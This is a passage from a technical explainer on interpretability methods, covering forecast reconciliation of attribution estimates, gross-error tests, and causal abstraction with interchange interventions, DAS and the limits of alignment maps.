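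Top-down reconciliation is riskier for contributions than for sales, because contributions can be negative. If the two groups' estimates were 0.5 and −0.4, they would sum to 0.1. If the circuit's estimate were 0.2, top-down reconciliation would double both group estimates, to 1.0 and −0.8, to close a gap of only 0.1.

*Least-squares* reconciliation uses all the estimates and finds the coherent numbers that require the smallest total squared change. Here, each estimate moves by a third of the gap, so the circuit falls to 0.933 and the groups rise to 0.567 and 0.367. This method treats the three estimates as equally reliable, but they rarely are.

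### The minimum-trace method

Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, introduced the method that most later work builds on. *Minimum-trace* reconciliation, or MinT, takes account of how reliable each estimate is:

$$\tilde{y} = S\,(S^\top W^{-1} S)^{-1} S^\top W^{-1}\,\hat{y}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ lists the original estimates at every level, in the same order as the rows of $S$, and $\tilde{y}$ lists the reconciled ones. $S^\top$ is the transpose of $S$. $W$ is the covariance matrix of the errors in $\hat{y}$. Its diagonal holds the variance of each error, and its other entries measure how much two errors vary together. Everything to the right of the leading $S$ turns the estimates into one set of bottom-level values. Multiplying by $S$ then adds these up, so the result is coherent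 whatever $W$ is. The method minimizes the *trace*, which is the sum of the error variances of the reconciled values.

Suppose the errors are independent, with variance 0.01 for the circuit and 0.04 for each group. MinT then gives 0.978 for the circuit and 0.589 and 0.389 for the groups. With one sum and independent errors, MinT moves each estimate by a share of the gap proportional to its variance. The variances total 0.09, so the circuit moves by 1/9 of the 0.20 gap and each group by 4/9.

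| | Circuit | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Bottom-up | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Top-down | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Least squares | 0.933 | 0.567 | 0.367 |
| MinT | 0.978 | 0.589 | 0.389 |

Geometrically, the three estimates are a point in three-dimensional space, and the coherent values form a plane in that space. Least squares moves the point to the nearest place on the plane. MinT does the same but measures distance differently:

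$$d^2(\hat{y}, z) = (\hat{y} - z)^\top W^{-1} (\hat{y} - z)$$

Dividing by the variances penalizes moving a precise estimate more than moving a noisy one. Both methods are *projections*, so they leave any point already on the plane unchanged.

Li and colleagues prove that MinT is also a set of weighted averages. For group 1 there are two estimates to average. The direct one is 0.50, with variance 0.04. The indirect one is the circuit minus group 2, which is 0.70, with variance 0.05. Weighting each in inverse proportion to its variance gives

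$$\tfrac{5}{9}(0.50) + \tfrac{4}{9}(0.70) = 0.589$$

So nearly half the weight in group 1's new contribution comes from measurements of things other than group 1. Li and colleagues say that this makes reconciled forecasts hard to defend in business, where the forecast for bottled water in one shop can change because of forecasts for unrelated products. The drawback is bigger in an explanation, because a group's contribution is meant to describe that group.

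Correlated errors can produce stranger results. Suppose the circuit's error has a correlation of 0.5 with each group's error, and nothing else changes. MinT then gives 1.04, 0.62 and 0.42, so the circuit's estimate ends up higher than both its direct estimate and the sum of its groups' direct estimates. The low sum suggests that the groups' estimates were too low, and if so, the circuit's direct estimate was probably too low as well. A researcher who wrongly assumed independence would have lowered the circuit's estimate instead.

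### What the proofs guarantee

Wickramasuriya and colleagues proved that, if the original forecasts are unbiased (their errors average out to zero), MinT has the lowest expected squared error, summed over all the series, of any linear method that keeps them unbiased. The proof requires the true $W$. *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024) shows that the linear methods that keep forecasts unbiased are exactly the projections. These include bottom-up but not top-down with fixed proportions, which can introduce bias because it would change even forecasts that already add up.

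Another guarantee holds in every single case and not just on average. If the true values $y$ are coherent, the reconciled values are at least as close to them as the original estimates were, as long as one measures distance with $W^{-1}$. Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, call this a notable property of MinT, and it follows from Pythagoras' theorem. The step from $\hat{y}$ to $\tilde{y}$ is at right angles to the plane, and the true values lie in the plane, so

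$$d^2(\hat{y}, y) = d^2(\tilde{y}, y) + d^2(\hat{y}, \tilde{y})$$

The guarantee covers neither ordinary squared error nor individual estimates. Suppose the true contributions are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.30, so the estimates for the groups were right and the estimate for the circuit was wrong. MinT lowers the weighted squared error from 4 to 3.56, as guaranteed, but it raises the ordinary squared error from 0.040 to 0.047 and makes both group estimates wrong by 0.089. Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024) warn in *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* that MinT can make a particular forecast worse, because it minimises an expected loss.

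Reconciliation usually improves forecasts overall. Wickramasuriya and colleagues found that MinT worked well in simulations and on Australian domestic tourism data, and Li and colleagues describe it as consistently more accurate than simple bottom-up and top-down methods. However, Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, note that the overall error can fall while forecasts at some levels become less accurate. According to *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection*, series with poor initial forecasts improve most, while some others get worse. The paper proposes leaving poor forecasts out of the calculation, which improved accuracy on Australian tourism and labour-force data.

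Sometimes it is best to ignore the separate estimate of the total. Neubauer and Filzmoser studied forecasts for short periods, such as quarters, that have to add up to a forecast for a longer one. They assumed that each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus fresh noise, and proved that MinT is then identical to bottom-up. The annual forecast has the same errors as the summed quarterly forecasts plus some of its own, so it adds no information. A separate estimate for a circuit would also add nothing if it were only a noisier version of the sum of its groups, so it is worth making only if its errors have a different source.

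The weak point in all of this is $W$, which nobody knows exactly. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2023), in *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series*, list the usual substitutes. The simplest is the identity matrix, which turns MinT into least squares. Another uses only the estimated variances and sets all the correlations to zero, and another uses the full sample covariance. *Shrinkage* is a compromise between the last two:

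$$W_{\text{shr}} = \lambda W_{\text{var}} + (1 - \lambda) W_{\text{sample}}$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Nugteren and colleagues report that shrinkage typically performs best. Aikawa and colleagues instead look for the reconciliation that does best under the least favourable $W$ within a plausible range, and found it more accurate than existing methods on five datasets. A cruder version of their idea is to reconcile with several plausible choices of $W$ and report how much the answer moves. In the example, switching from least squares to MinT moves group 1 only from 0.567 to 0.589.

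### Setting it up for a network

$S$ is easy to write down when the units are nested. It has one column for each of the smallest units and one row for each unit at any level, with a 1 where the column's unit belongs to the row's unit and a 0 elsewhere. An MLP block with 9,216 neurons needs 9,217 rows, one for the block and one for each neuron. Any other term in the sum, such as a constant or an SAE's error term, also needs a column. If that column is missing, reconciliation will spread the term's contribution among the other units without any warning.

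Neurons and features do not nest. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo deal with a similar problem in national accounts, where economists break down gross domestic product once by type of income and once by type of spending. The two breakdowns share nothing but their total. One can write any such system as $Ky = 0$, where each row of $K$ is one constraint. Suppose $y$ lists a total, two groups of features and two groups of neurons, with the SAE's error and offset counted among the features. Then

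$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the MinT formula becomes

$$\tilde{y} = \hat{y} - W K^\top (K W K^\top)^{-1} K \hat{y}$$

The product $K\hat{y}$ lists the gaps, and the matrices in front of it distribute them among the estimates. When both formulas apply, they give the same answer, but this one only requires inverting a matrix with one row per constraint. *FoReco and FoRecoML* (2026), a toolbox for the statistical language R, accepts either description of the constraints.

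The SAE equation also allows a finer link between neurons and features. The part of feature $j$'s contribution that passes through neuron $i$ is $f_j\,d_{j,i}\,g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at that neuron. In the earlier example with two neurons and two features, these parts form a table:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | SAE error | Total for neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 6 |
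| Neuron 2 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Total for feature | 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5 |

Forecasters call this a *grouped* structure, and it arises when they break down sales by both product and region. The table shows why neuron 2 opposes the behaviour although neither feature does overall. Feature 2 has a negative effect through neuron 2, but its positive effect through neuron 1 outweighs it. For a block with 9,216 neurons and a dictionary of 16,384 features, the table would need about 150 million cells, so for most purposes it will only be practical to constrain the total.

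Two dictionaries of different sizes are harder to connect. $K$ can hold weights other than 1 and −1, so it can represent a feature from the small dictionary as a weighted sum of features from the large one, but such a sum is usually only approximate. Unless the remainder is included as its own unit, reconciliation will enforce a false constraint.

To estimate $W$, a researcher can resample the prompts many times, recompute the contributions at every level each time, and take the covariance across repeats. $W$ should measure the uncertainty of the average contribution rather than the variation between prompts. If a circuit's contribution has a standard deviation of 1 from prompt to prompt, its average over 100 prompts has a variance of 0.01. The repeats can also include SAEs trained from different random starting weights. Individual features often fail to reappear in another SAE, so this only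 works for groups that a rule can pick out in each SAE, such as all the features that respond to plural nouns. With thousands of units and perhaps a hundred repeats, the sample covariance will be far too noisy to use without shrinkage.

A researcher may have several estimates for each unit, for example one from integrated gradients and one from RelP. *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series* (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2024) derives a formula that combines several experts' forecasts of each series and makes the results coherent in the same step. The formula's forecasts were more accurate than those from standard combination or reconciliation methods on Australian electricity generation data. Applying the formula to attributions would require methods that estimate the same quantity, which integrated gradients and RelP did not do as Li and Subramani used them.

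### Testing the gap before closing it

Reconciliation treats the gap as noise, so a researcher should first check whether noise could explain it. If the errors are independent, the variance of the gap is the sum of the three variances, 0.09, and its standard error is 0.30. The gap of 0.20 is 0.67 standard errors. Noise alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

Suppose the researcher uses a hundred times as many prompts and gets the same three estimates. The variances are a hundred times smaller, the standard error is 0.03, and the gap is 6.7 standard errors, which noise would almost never produce. Something else must be wrong, such as a missing error term or a mismatched baseline. But MinT still gives 0.978, 0.589 and 0.389, because multiplying $W$ by a constant doesn't change its result. The reconciled numbers add up, so a reader who sees only those numbers can't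 detect the fault.

A small gap is weaker evidence than a large one. With a standard error of 0.30, a test at the 5% level would detect a true gap of 0.20 about 10% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the researcher would need about 18 times as many prompts.

If both levels use the same prompts, their errors are likely to be correlated, which also changes the calculation. It is then simpler to compute the gap on each prompt and find the standard error of the average gap. No statistics are needed when the contributions come from one gradient at one site, because any gap beyond rounding error is a mistake.

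Engineers have a well-developed version of this test. In a chemical plant, the flows into a unit must equal the flows out, but the meters never quite agree. Engineers adjust the readings with the same formula as MinT and call this *data reconciliation*. They also run tests for *gross errors*, which are faults such as a badly calibrated meter, as opposed to random noise. Gerber, Auret and Aldrich (2014), in *The Application of Classification Methods to the Gross Error Detection Problem*, set out the standard tests. In the notation used here, with $r = K\hat{y}$ for the gaps and $a = \hat{y} - \tilde{y}$ for the adjustments, they are:

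- The global test computes $r^\top (K W K^\top)^{-1} r$ and compares it with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as there are constraints. It asks whether anything is wrong at all.
- The nodal test divides each gap by its standard error, to find out which sum fails.
- The measurement test divides each adjustment by its standard error, to find out which estimate is at fault.

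The global statistic equals $d^2(\hat{y}, \tilde{y})$, the amount by which MinT reduces the weighted squared error if the true values are coherent. So the largest guaranteed improvements come with the strongest evidence that something is wrong with the estimates or the constraints. This is a serious warning for anyone who wants to use reconciliation to make an explanation coherent.

When researchers test many sums, they also need a stricter threshold. Gerber and colleagues use the Šidák correction, which sets the significance level of each of $m$ tests to $1 - (1 - \alpha)^{1/m}$ to keep the overall level at $\alpha$. With one sum in each of 26 layers and an overall level of 5%, a gap has to exceed about 3.1 standard errors instead of 1.96.

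### Finding the faulty estimate

With only one sum, no test can identify which estimate is wrong, so another constraint is needed. The measurement test gives the circuit and both groups the same score of 6.7 because all three adjustments are multiples of a single gap.

Suppose the researcher also divides the same total between two groups of neurons and estimates their contributions at 0.55 and 0.46, again with variances of 0.0004 and independent errors. The neurons' sum differs from the total by only 0.01, or 0.3 standard errors, while the features' sum still differs from it by 6.7 standard errors. The nodal test therefore points to the features. The measurement test gives both feature groups a score of 6.7, the total a score of 4.2 and the neuron groups a score of 1.1. It still cannot distinguish between the two feature groups, and it flags the total even though the neurons' sum is close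 to it.

The same thing happens with real meters. *Flow Fusion* (Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad, 2024) describes a Norwegian oil field where a physical meter, a simulation and a machine-learning model independently estimate each well's flow. For parts of ten days in 2021, the simulation for one well reported no flow although the well was producing. Reconciliation pulled the well's estimated flow towards the faulty reading, and the measurement test then flagged the good estimates along with the faulty one, so it identified the right well but not which estimate was wrong. Extra rules, such as ignoring a reading that falls very low when the well should be producing, allowed the system to drop the simulation and reconcile the remaining estimates.

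A researcher would follow a similar procedure for a network. After a failed test, they would find the sum that fails, check the settings on both sides, remove or recompute the suspect estimate, and only then consider reconciling. This is much easier with several estimates for each unit, which is a better reason to run two attribution methods than averaging their estimates.

These tests are strictly valid only for linear constraints. Gerber and colleagues tried an alternative on a process with nonlinear constraints. They simulated thousands of sets of readings, added errors of known size, and trained classifiers to find them. The best classifier was clearly better than the measurement test at finding errors larger than two standard deviations, but the measurement test did better on smaller errors. Interpretability researchers could calibrate their own checks in the same way, by deliberately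 dropping an error term or changing a baseline and seeing whether the test detects the change.

### Penalties during training

One can train a forecasting model to produce nearly coherent forecasts instead of correcting them afterwards. Nugteren and colleagues penalize the gap between a total and the sum of its parts, with an adjustable setting for how much incoherence to tolerate. *CoRe* (Cristian, Harsha and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty to the weights of a neural network's last layer. If those weights satisfy the sums exactly, so will the forecasts for any input, including inputs unlike the training data. A penalty that tolerates some incoherence is useful when the data don't quite add up, for example because of reporting errors.

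By analogy, one could train a small and a large dictionary of features together and penalise any difference between a coarse feature's contribution and the total contribution of its finer features. This might make the dictionaries easier to compare, but it would not prevent absorption, which shifts contribution from one feature to another without changing the total.

### Where the analogy fails

National sales are the sum of regional sales by definition, and the oil that leaves a field must have come from its wells, but many causal effects need not add up. Suppose ablating a circuit has an effect of exactly 1.00, ablating each of its two halves separately has effects of exactly 0.50 and 0.30, and the missing 0.20 is a real interaction between the halves. Every reconciliation method would replace at least one correct number with an incorrect one. The guarantee based on Pythagoras' theorem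 no longer applies, because the true values do not lie on the plane. Adding the interaction to $S$ as a third part would make the numbers add up, but would leave nothing to reconcile.

Ratios cause a milder form of the same problem. Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints*, study quantities such as the unemployment rate, where the coherent values form a curved surface instead of a plane. Projecting onto a curved surface can move a forecast further from the truth. They prove that projection helps whenever the truth lies within a certain distance of the reconciled forecast, and that this distance shrinks as the surface becomes more curved. On US mortality and Australian unemployment data, the method still improved accuracy significantly. Faithfulness is also a ratio of two estimated quantities, so it is safer to reconcile the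 underlying logit differences and calculate percentages afterwards.

Forecasters also eventually learn what happened, so they can estimate $W$ from past errors and discover if reconciliation has been making one region's forecasts worse. But a contribution has no later outcome to check it against. Repeating an analysis shows how much the estimates vary but not whether they are biased, and MinT assumes they are unbiased. If an attribution method counts every multiplication twice, it will do so on every run, and MinT will give its estimates extra weight because their variance is low.

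In this respect, the older uses of reconciliation are closer to interpretability than forecasting is. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo trace the method back to work by Stone and colleagues in 1942 on adjusting noisy data to satisfy accounting identities. Nobody later observes a country's true income, so statisticians have to judge the reliability of each source by other means. Interpretability researchers, however, can measure some effects directly. They could run the intervention for a sample of units, compare the results with the attribution estimates, and use the errors to estimate both the bias and $W$.

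The same advantage makes reconciliation less necessary. A forecaster can't observe next month in advance, but a researcher who finds a noisy gap can usually run more prompts, which reduces the noise without mixing one unit's contribution with another's. Reconciliation makes most sense where further measurement takes a lot of compute and the sum has to hold. Even then, the original estimates should appear beside the reconciled ones. Least squares, for instance, would assign part of the gap to a feature that was inactive on every prompt, and a reader who saw only the adjusted figure couldn't tell that this had happened.

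## Checking whether interventions agree across levels

*Causal abstraction* tests whether an intervention on the network has the result that a simpler description predicts. Unlike reconciliation, it doesn't need contributions to add up. Researchers have applied it to neural networks for several years, so it is far better tested there than forecast reconciliation. But the error bounds for chains of levels and the merging of partial models, described below, come from general work on causal models rather than work on neural networks.

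### Causal models and the matching requirement

A *causal model* is a set of variables with a rule, or *mechanism*, for computing each variable from the others. An *intervention* replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant chosen by the researcher, so the variable takes that value regardless of its usual causes. Variables that depend on it are then computed from that value. A neural network is a causal model with one variable per activation and mechanisms that come from its weights. A rule such as "find the subject's number, then choose the verb to match" is also a causal model.

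Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the theory for interpretability. Let $L$ be the detailed model and $H$ the coarse one. A function $\tau$ translates a complete state of $L$ into a state of $H$, and a function $\omega$ translates interventions on $L$ into interventions on $H$. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if

$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

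for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. Here $L_i$ is the detailed model after intervention $i$, and Solve gives the values that all the variables then take. The left side intervenes and then translates. The right side translates and then intervenes.

For a network, both functions come from the *alignment map*. This map assigns a part of the activations to each coarse variable and matches the activations in that part to the variable's values. It can leave some activations unassigned.

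A tiny network that finds the larger of two positive numbers shows how much this requirement adds to matching outputs. It computes

$$y_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad y_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad y_3 = x_1 + x_2$$

and outputs half their sum. Geiger and colleagues simplify it to a model with one yes-or-no variable, "is $x_1$ at least as large as $x_2$?", which outputs $x_1$ for yes and $x_2$ for no. The two models agree on every input. But suppose the inputs are 2 and 3, and a researcher sets $y_1$ and $y_2$ to 5 and 0, the values they would have for inputs of 7 and 2. The network outputs (5 + 0 + 5)/2 = 5. In the simple model the variable becomes "yes", so the output is 2.

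This simplification, which the paper presents as an abstraction, is one only for interventions on the inputs. A better model uses the size of the gap between the two numbers as its variable. The intervention sets the gap to 5, and adding the inputs' sum and halving the total gives 5, as in the network.

### Separate neurons or separate directions

In a *constructive* abstraction, each coarse variable has its own set of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two sets. This is the older and stricter kind of abstraction, and polysemantic neurons are a problem for it.

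A *distributed* abstraction applies an invertible function, usually a rotation, to each layer's activations, then assigns separate sets of the new coordinates to the coarse variables. Each variable has its own directions, but two variables can be spread across all the same neurons.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which a network outputs 1 if its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1. Its two hidden neurons store the inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees:

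| Inputs | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.34, 0.94 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94, −0.34 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28, 0.60 |

One can try to change $x_1$ to 1 in the first row by copying a neuron from the second row. Copying the first neuron gives (0.94, 0.94), which matches none of the rows, and the network outputs 0. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees, changing the first coordinate to 1 and rotating forward again gives (1.28, 0.60), and the network outputs 1, as it should. The network therefore fails a test for separate neurons but passes one for separate directions.

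### An interchange intervention, step by step

An activation vector chosen by hand may be one that the network never produces. An *interchange intervention* instead runs the network on a *base* input while setting some activations to the values they take on a *source* input.

The standard teaching example is a task with four shapes. The right answer is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two also match, or if neither pair matches. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches, and compares them. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to carry it out. The first four neurons of its first hidden layer depend only on the first pair, and the other four depend only on the second. A test of the second variable goes as follows:

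1. Choose a base input, such as pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, and a source input, such as square, pentagon, triangle, triangle.
2. Run the network on the source and record the last four neurons of the first hidden layer.
3. Run it on the base, but replace those four neurons' activations with the recorded ones. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Do the same in the algorithm, by running it on the base with its second variable taken from the source.
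5. Compare the two outputs.

| Run of the algorithm | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | yes | no | false |
| Source | no | yes | false |
| Base, with second variable from source | yes | yes | true |

This is a good pair of inputs because the algorithm predicts an output that neither run gives by itself.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the outputs agree:

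$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{out}_L(i_n) = \text{out}_H(\omega(i_n))\big]$$

With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of base and source, and 531,441 ways to choose a base and a separate source for each variable. The hand-built network agrees with the algorithm on all of them.

An IIA is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. With two possible outputs, guessing gives about 50%. When the algorithm predicts that a swap will leave the output unchanged, the prediction is correct even if the swapped activations have no effect on the output, so cases where it predicts a change are worth reporting separately. An IIA of 70% could mean that the algorithm describes the network perfectly on some inputs and badly on others, in which case the inputs may need to be split into groups.

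Interchange interventions have one direct link to additive attribution. If one computes integrated gradients at a site, using the source activations as the baseline, the neurons' contributions add up to exactly the effect of an interchange intervention on the whole site. Geiger and colleagues point this out, and add that computing an integral is an inefficient way to find the result of a single swap. The equality holds only for the total, so it can't be used to predict the effect of swapping half of the neurons.

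### Learning the rotation

In a trained network nobody knows in advance which directions carry a variable. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns them. The researcher chooses a layer, an algorithm and the number of directions $k$ to give a variable. DAS starts with an arbitrary rotation $Q$ and repeatedly does the following with the network's own weights frozen:

$$h' = h_b + Q^\top P\,Q\,(h_s - h_b)$$

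The vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the layer's activations on the base and the source, and $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. The formula rotates the difference between the two vectors, keeps the part in the chosen directions, rotates it back and adds it to the base. The network continues from $h'$, and DAS compares the network's output with the algorithm's and adjusts $Q$ to make the correct output more likely. The final IIA is computed on pairs that the search did not use.

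On the shapes task, DAS found such a rotation for a trained network even though the algorithm was not visible in its weights. But the result depends on the layer. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in a network with three hidden layers, and IIA fell substantially in the third.

DAS searches for directions that make the network follow a particular algorithm, whereas an SAE learns its features without being given an algorithm. DAS can therefore test a hypothesis directly, but it can't suggest one that the researcher hasn't thought of.

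### Features and circuits as abstractions

An SAE would fit the framework neatly if it reconstructed activations perfectly. Its encoder would translate activations into features, and its decoder would translate them back. Since reconstruction is never perfect, Geiger and colleagues treat SAEs as approximate translations. A researcher who swaps a feature's strength between two runs must also decide how to handle the error term, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If the researcher keeps the base run's error, everything the SAE missed stays at its base value, including any part of the variable under test.

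Having more features than dimensions causes another difficulty. In the earlier superposition example, three features lie at 120 degrees to each other. Suppose only the first is present, at strength 1, and a researcher also sets the second to 1 and decodes. The SAE then encodes the resulting vector as both features at strength 0.5. Setting one feature has changed the other, so they are not separate variables in the required sense. This may cause little trouble on real text if the features rarely occur together, but an intervention can easily create combinations that real text does not.

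Circuits fit more easily, but as a coarse model. Geiger and colleagues represent a circuit claim with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch for whether the researcher has cut every connection outside the circuit. The claim holds if the behaviour persists when those connections are cut. A perfect faithfulness score therefore establishes an abstraction, but one with no variables for what the parts of the circuit compute. To claim that one head finds the subject's number and another copies it, a researcher needs variables for those quantities and interventions on them.

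*Causal scrubbing*, a well-known test of circuits, only partly checks whether interventions agree across levels. It replaces activations with those from other inputs on which the coarse variable has the same value, then checks whether performance is preserved. This tests whether other differences between the inputs are irrelevant, but not whether changing the variable changes the output accordingly.

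Ablating the single direction in pythia-1b showed that it matters for verb agreement, but did not show whether it carries grammatical number. Swapping the activation's component along that direction between singular and plural sentences would test this.

### Adding a third level

If a translation from neurons to features and another from features to an algorithm are both exact, the combined translation from neurons to the algorithm is also exact. If the translations are approximate, the error must not grow unpredictably as they are combined.

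Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, define one. Their coarse interventions come with instructions for carrying them out in the detailed model, which may involve a random choice among several detailed interventions. For each set of coarse variables $S$ and values $x$, they compare two probability distributions over the coarse variables:

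$$\text{error} = \max_{S,\,x}\; d\big(P_H(\cdot \mid do(S = x)),\; P_{L \to H}(\cdot \mid do(S = x))\big)$$

The first distribution is the coarse model's prediction. The second comes from intervening in the detailed model and translating the result. The distance $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

They prove that the error of a chain of translations is at most the sum of the errors of its links. If the translation from neurons to features has an error of 0.05 and the one from features to the algorithm has an error of 0.08, the error from neurons to the algorithm is at most 0.13. This holds because applying the same translation to two distributions can't move them further apart, so the first error does not grow when the second translation is applied. By the triangle inequality, the total error is then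 at most the sum of the two.

The choice of distance matters. In an example with two air conditioners, Rischel and Weichwald simplify a model of room temperature twice. Measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more familiar way to compare distributions, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the whole chain has an error of 1.52. With their distance, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the whole chain has an error of 0.37.

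Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, has both of the required properties and so satisfies the same bound. It is also easier to interpret, since an error of 0.13 means that no event's probability is off by more than 13 percentage points. Its scale differs from that of the Jensen–Shannon distance. For example, if a rule always predicts a plural verb and the network produces one 90% of the time, the total variation distance is 0.10 and the Jensen–Shannon distance is about 0.23.

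The bound relies on several assumptions:

- Each model has finitely many variables with finitely many values and no causal loops. Activations are continuous, so a researcher has to sort them into bins or use a distance for continuous values, with translations that don't stretch it.
- The middle model is the same in both links. A list of features is not yet a causal model. It also needs mechanisms for how earlier features determine later ones.
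- The error is a worst case over every intervention, so sampling a few hundred gives only a lower estimate. One intervention that always gives the wrong result is enough to make a link's error 1, and the bound is then useless.

A rotation satisfies the first link exactly, because it loses no information and one can rewrite the network's mechanisms in the new coordinates, so all the error comes from the step to the algorithm. A translation through SAE features has error at both steps.

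The sum of the links' errors is only an upper limit on the error of the whole chain. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) note that a chain can have less error than its first link, for example when the second translation undoes the first one's mistake.

IIA does not satisfy this bound in general, so scores of 95% and 92% for the two links do not guarantee 87% for the chain. IIA compares only outputs and averages over the interventions the researcher sampled. If the second link fails mainly on a kind of intervention that was rare in its own test but is common in the test of the whole chain, the chain's score can be far below 87%. The bound holds if the second link's test uses exactly the interventions produced by translating those in the first link's test, and if the coarse prediction depends only on the middle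 model's output, but few studies are set up this way.

### Two correct steps can make a wrong whole

Within a single abstraction, the error along a chain from cause to effect can exceed the sum of the errors at each step. Zennaro and colleagues prove that zero error from $X$ to $Y$ and from $Y$ to $Z$ does not ensure zero error from $X$ to $Z$.

For example, let $X$ be a fair coin flip in the detailed model. $Y$ copies $X$, and $Z$ is 1 if $X$ and $Y$ differ. In the coarse model $Y$ also copies $X$, but $Z$ is a separate coin flip. In both models, intervening on $X$ has the same effect on $Y$, and intervening on $Y$ has the same effect on $Z$. The effect on $Z$ matches because $X$ is still random in the detailed model, so $Z$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But setting $X$ always gives $Z = 0$ in the detailed model and only half the time in the coarse model, which lacks the direct route from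 $X$ to $Z$.

The residual stream gives transformers such routes everywhere. So confirming that a head passes the subject's number to some neurons, and that those neurons affect the verb, doesn't confirm the whole account. One also has to change the subject's number and check the verb.

Zennaro and colleagues prove a similar result for joint causes. An abstraction can be exact for interventions on either of two variables alone but wrong for interventions on both. Testing everything soon takes a lot of work, because three coarse variables allow 12 choices of a set to change and a separate set to observe, and ten allow about 57,000. Zennaro and colleagues suggest limiting the tests to those that matter for the intended use, such as changing all the direct causes of each variable together.

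### Combining partial explanations

Ordinary abstraction assumes that one detailed model covers every variable in the coarse model. Interpretability researchers often have several partial accounts instead. One study might explain how an attention head moves the subject's grammatical number to the verb position, while another might explain how neurons in late layers turn that number into a verb form.

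*Causal embeddings* relax the assumption. Each partial model maps into only some of the coarse model's variables, and interventions have to match on those variables. For example, a coarse model of subject-verb agreement could have three variables: the subject's number, the number available at the verb position, and the verb form. The first study would cover the first two and the second study the last two. Two explanations at different levels can then be checked against the same coarse model, even if neither can be translated into the other.

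The two partial models share the middle variable, so they can still conflict over which activations carry it or which values those activations stand for. As in the coin-flip example, both partial models can match the network perfectly while the combined model misses a direct route from subject to verb. A researcher would still need at least one experiment on the whole path.

### Any network can match any algorithm

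The most serious objection concerns the alignment map. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task is a distributed abstraction of every network that solves the task. Passing the test would then reveal nothing about the network. The theorem covers interchange interventions, where the values come from other inputs, and has five assumptions:

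- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The first two explain most of the result. If a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute the value of any variable that depends on the input, whether or not the network ever computes it. The third lets the map turn any combination of swapped values into activations that lead to the algorithm's answer, so the map computes the answer and the network only has to pass it on.

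The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce nearly all outputs in practice.

Their experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. On the IOI task, they tried to align the middle layer of Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters with an algorithm whose one variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. When the map was a small invertible neural network, IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size, none of which can do the task. In the 410-million model it was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. When the map was a rotation instead, IIA roughly followed the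 model's own performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. IIA was low when the training and test sentences used different names. The maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test that reused those names would have missed this failure. On the shapes task, the method also failed to align an algorithm that begins by copying the first shape. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps were too small.

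### Linear maps can mislead too

The theorem's conclusion no longer follows when the map is restricted to rotations, but a rotation can still create an effect that the network doesn't normally have. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens. Suppose neuron $a$ tracks whether the subject is singular or plural but no later component uses it, and neuron $b$ can change the verb but is always 0 on these sentences. The activations are (0, 0) for singular subjects and (1, 0) for plural ones. If DAS picks the direction halfway between the two neurons, swapping the plural value along that direction into a singular sentence gives (0.5, 0.5). Neuron $b$ is now active and changes the verb, although it was 0 in both original runs.

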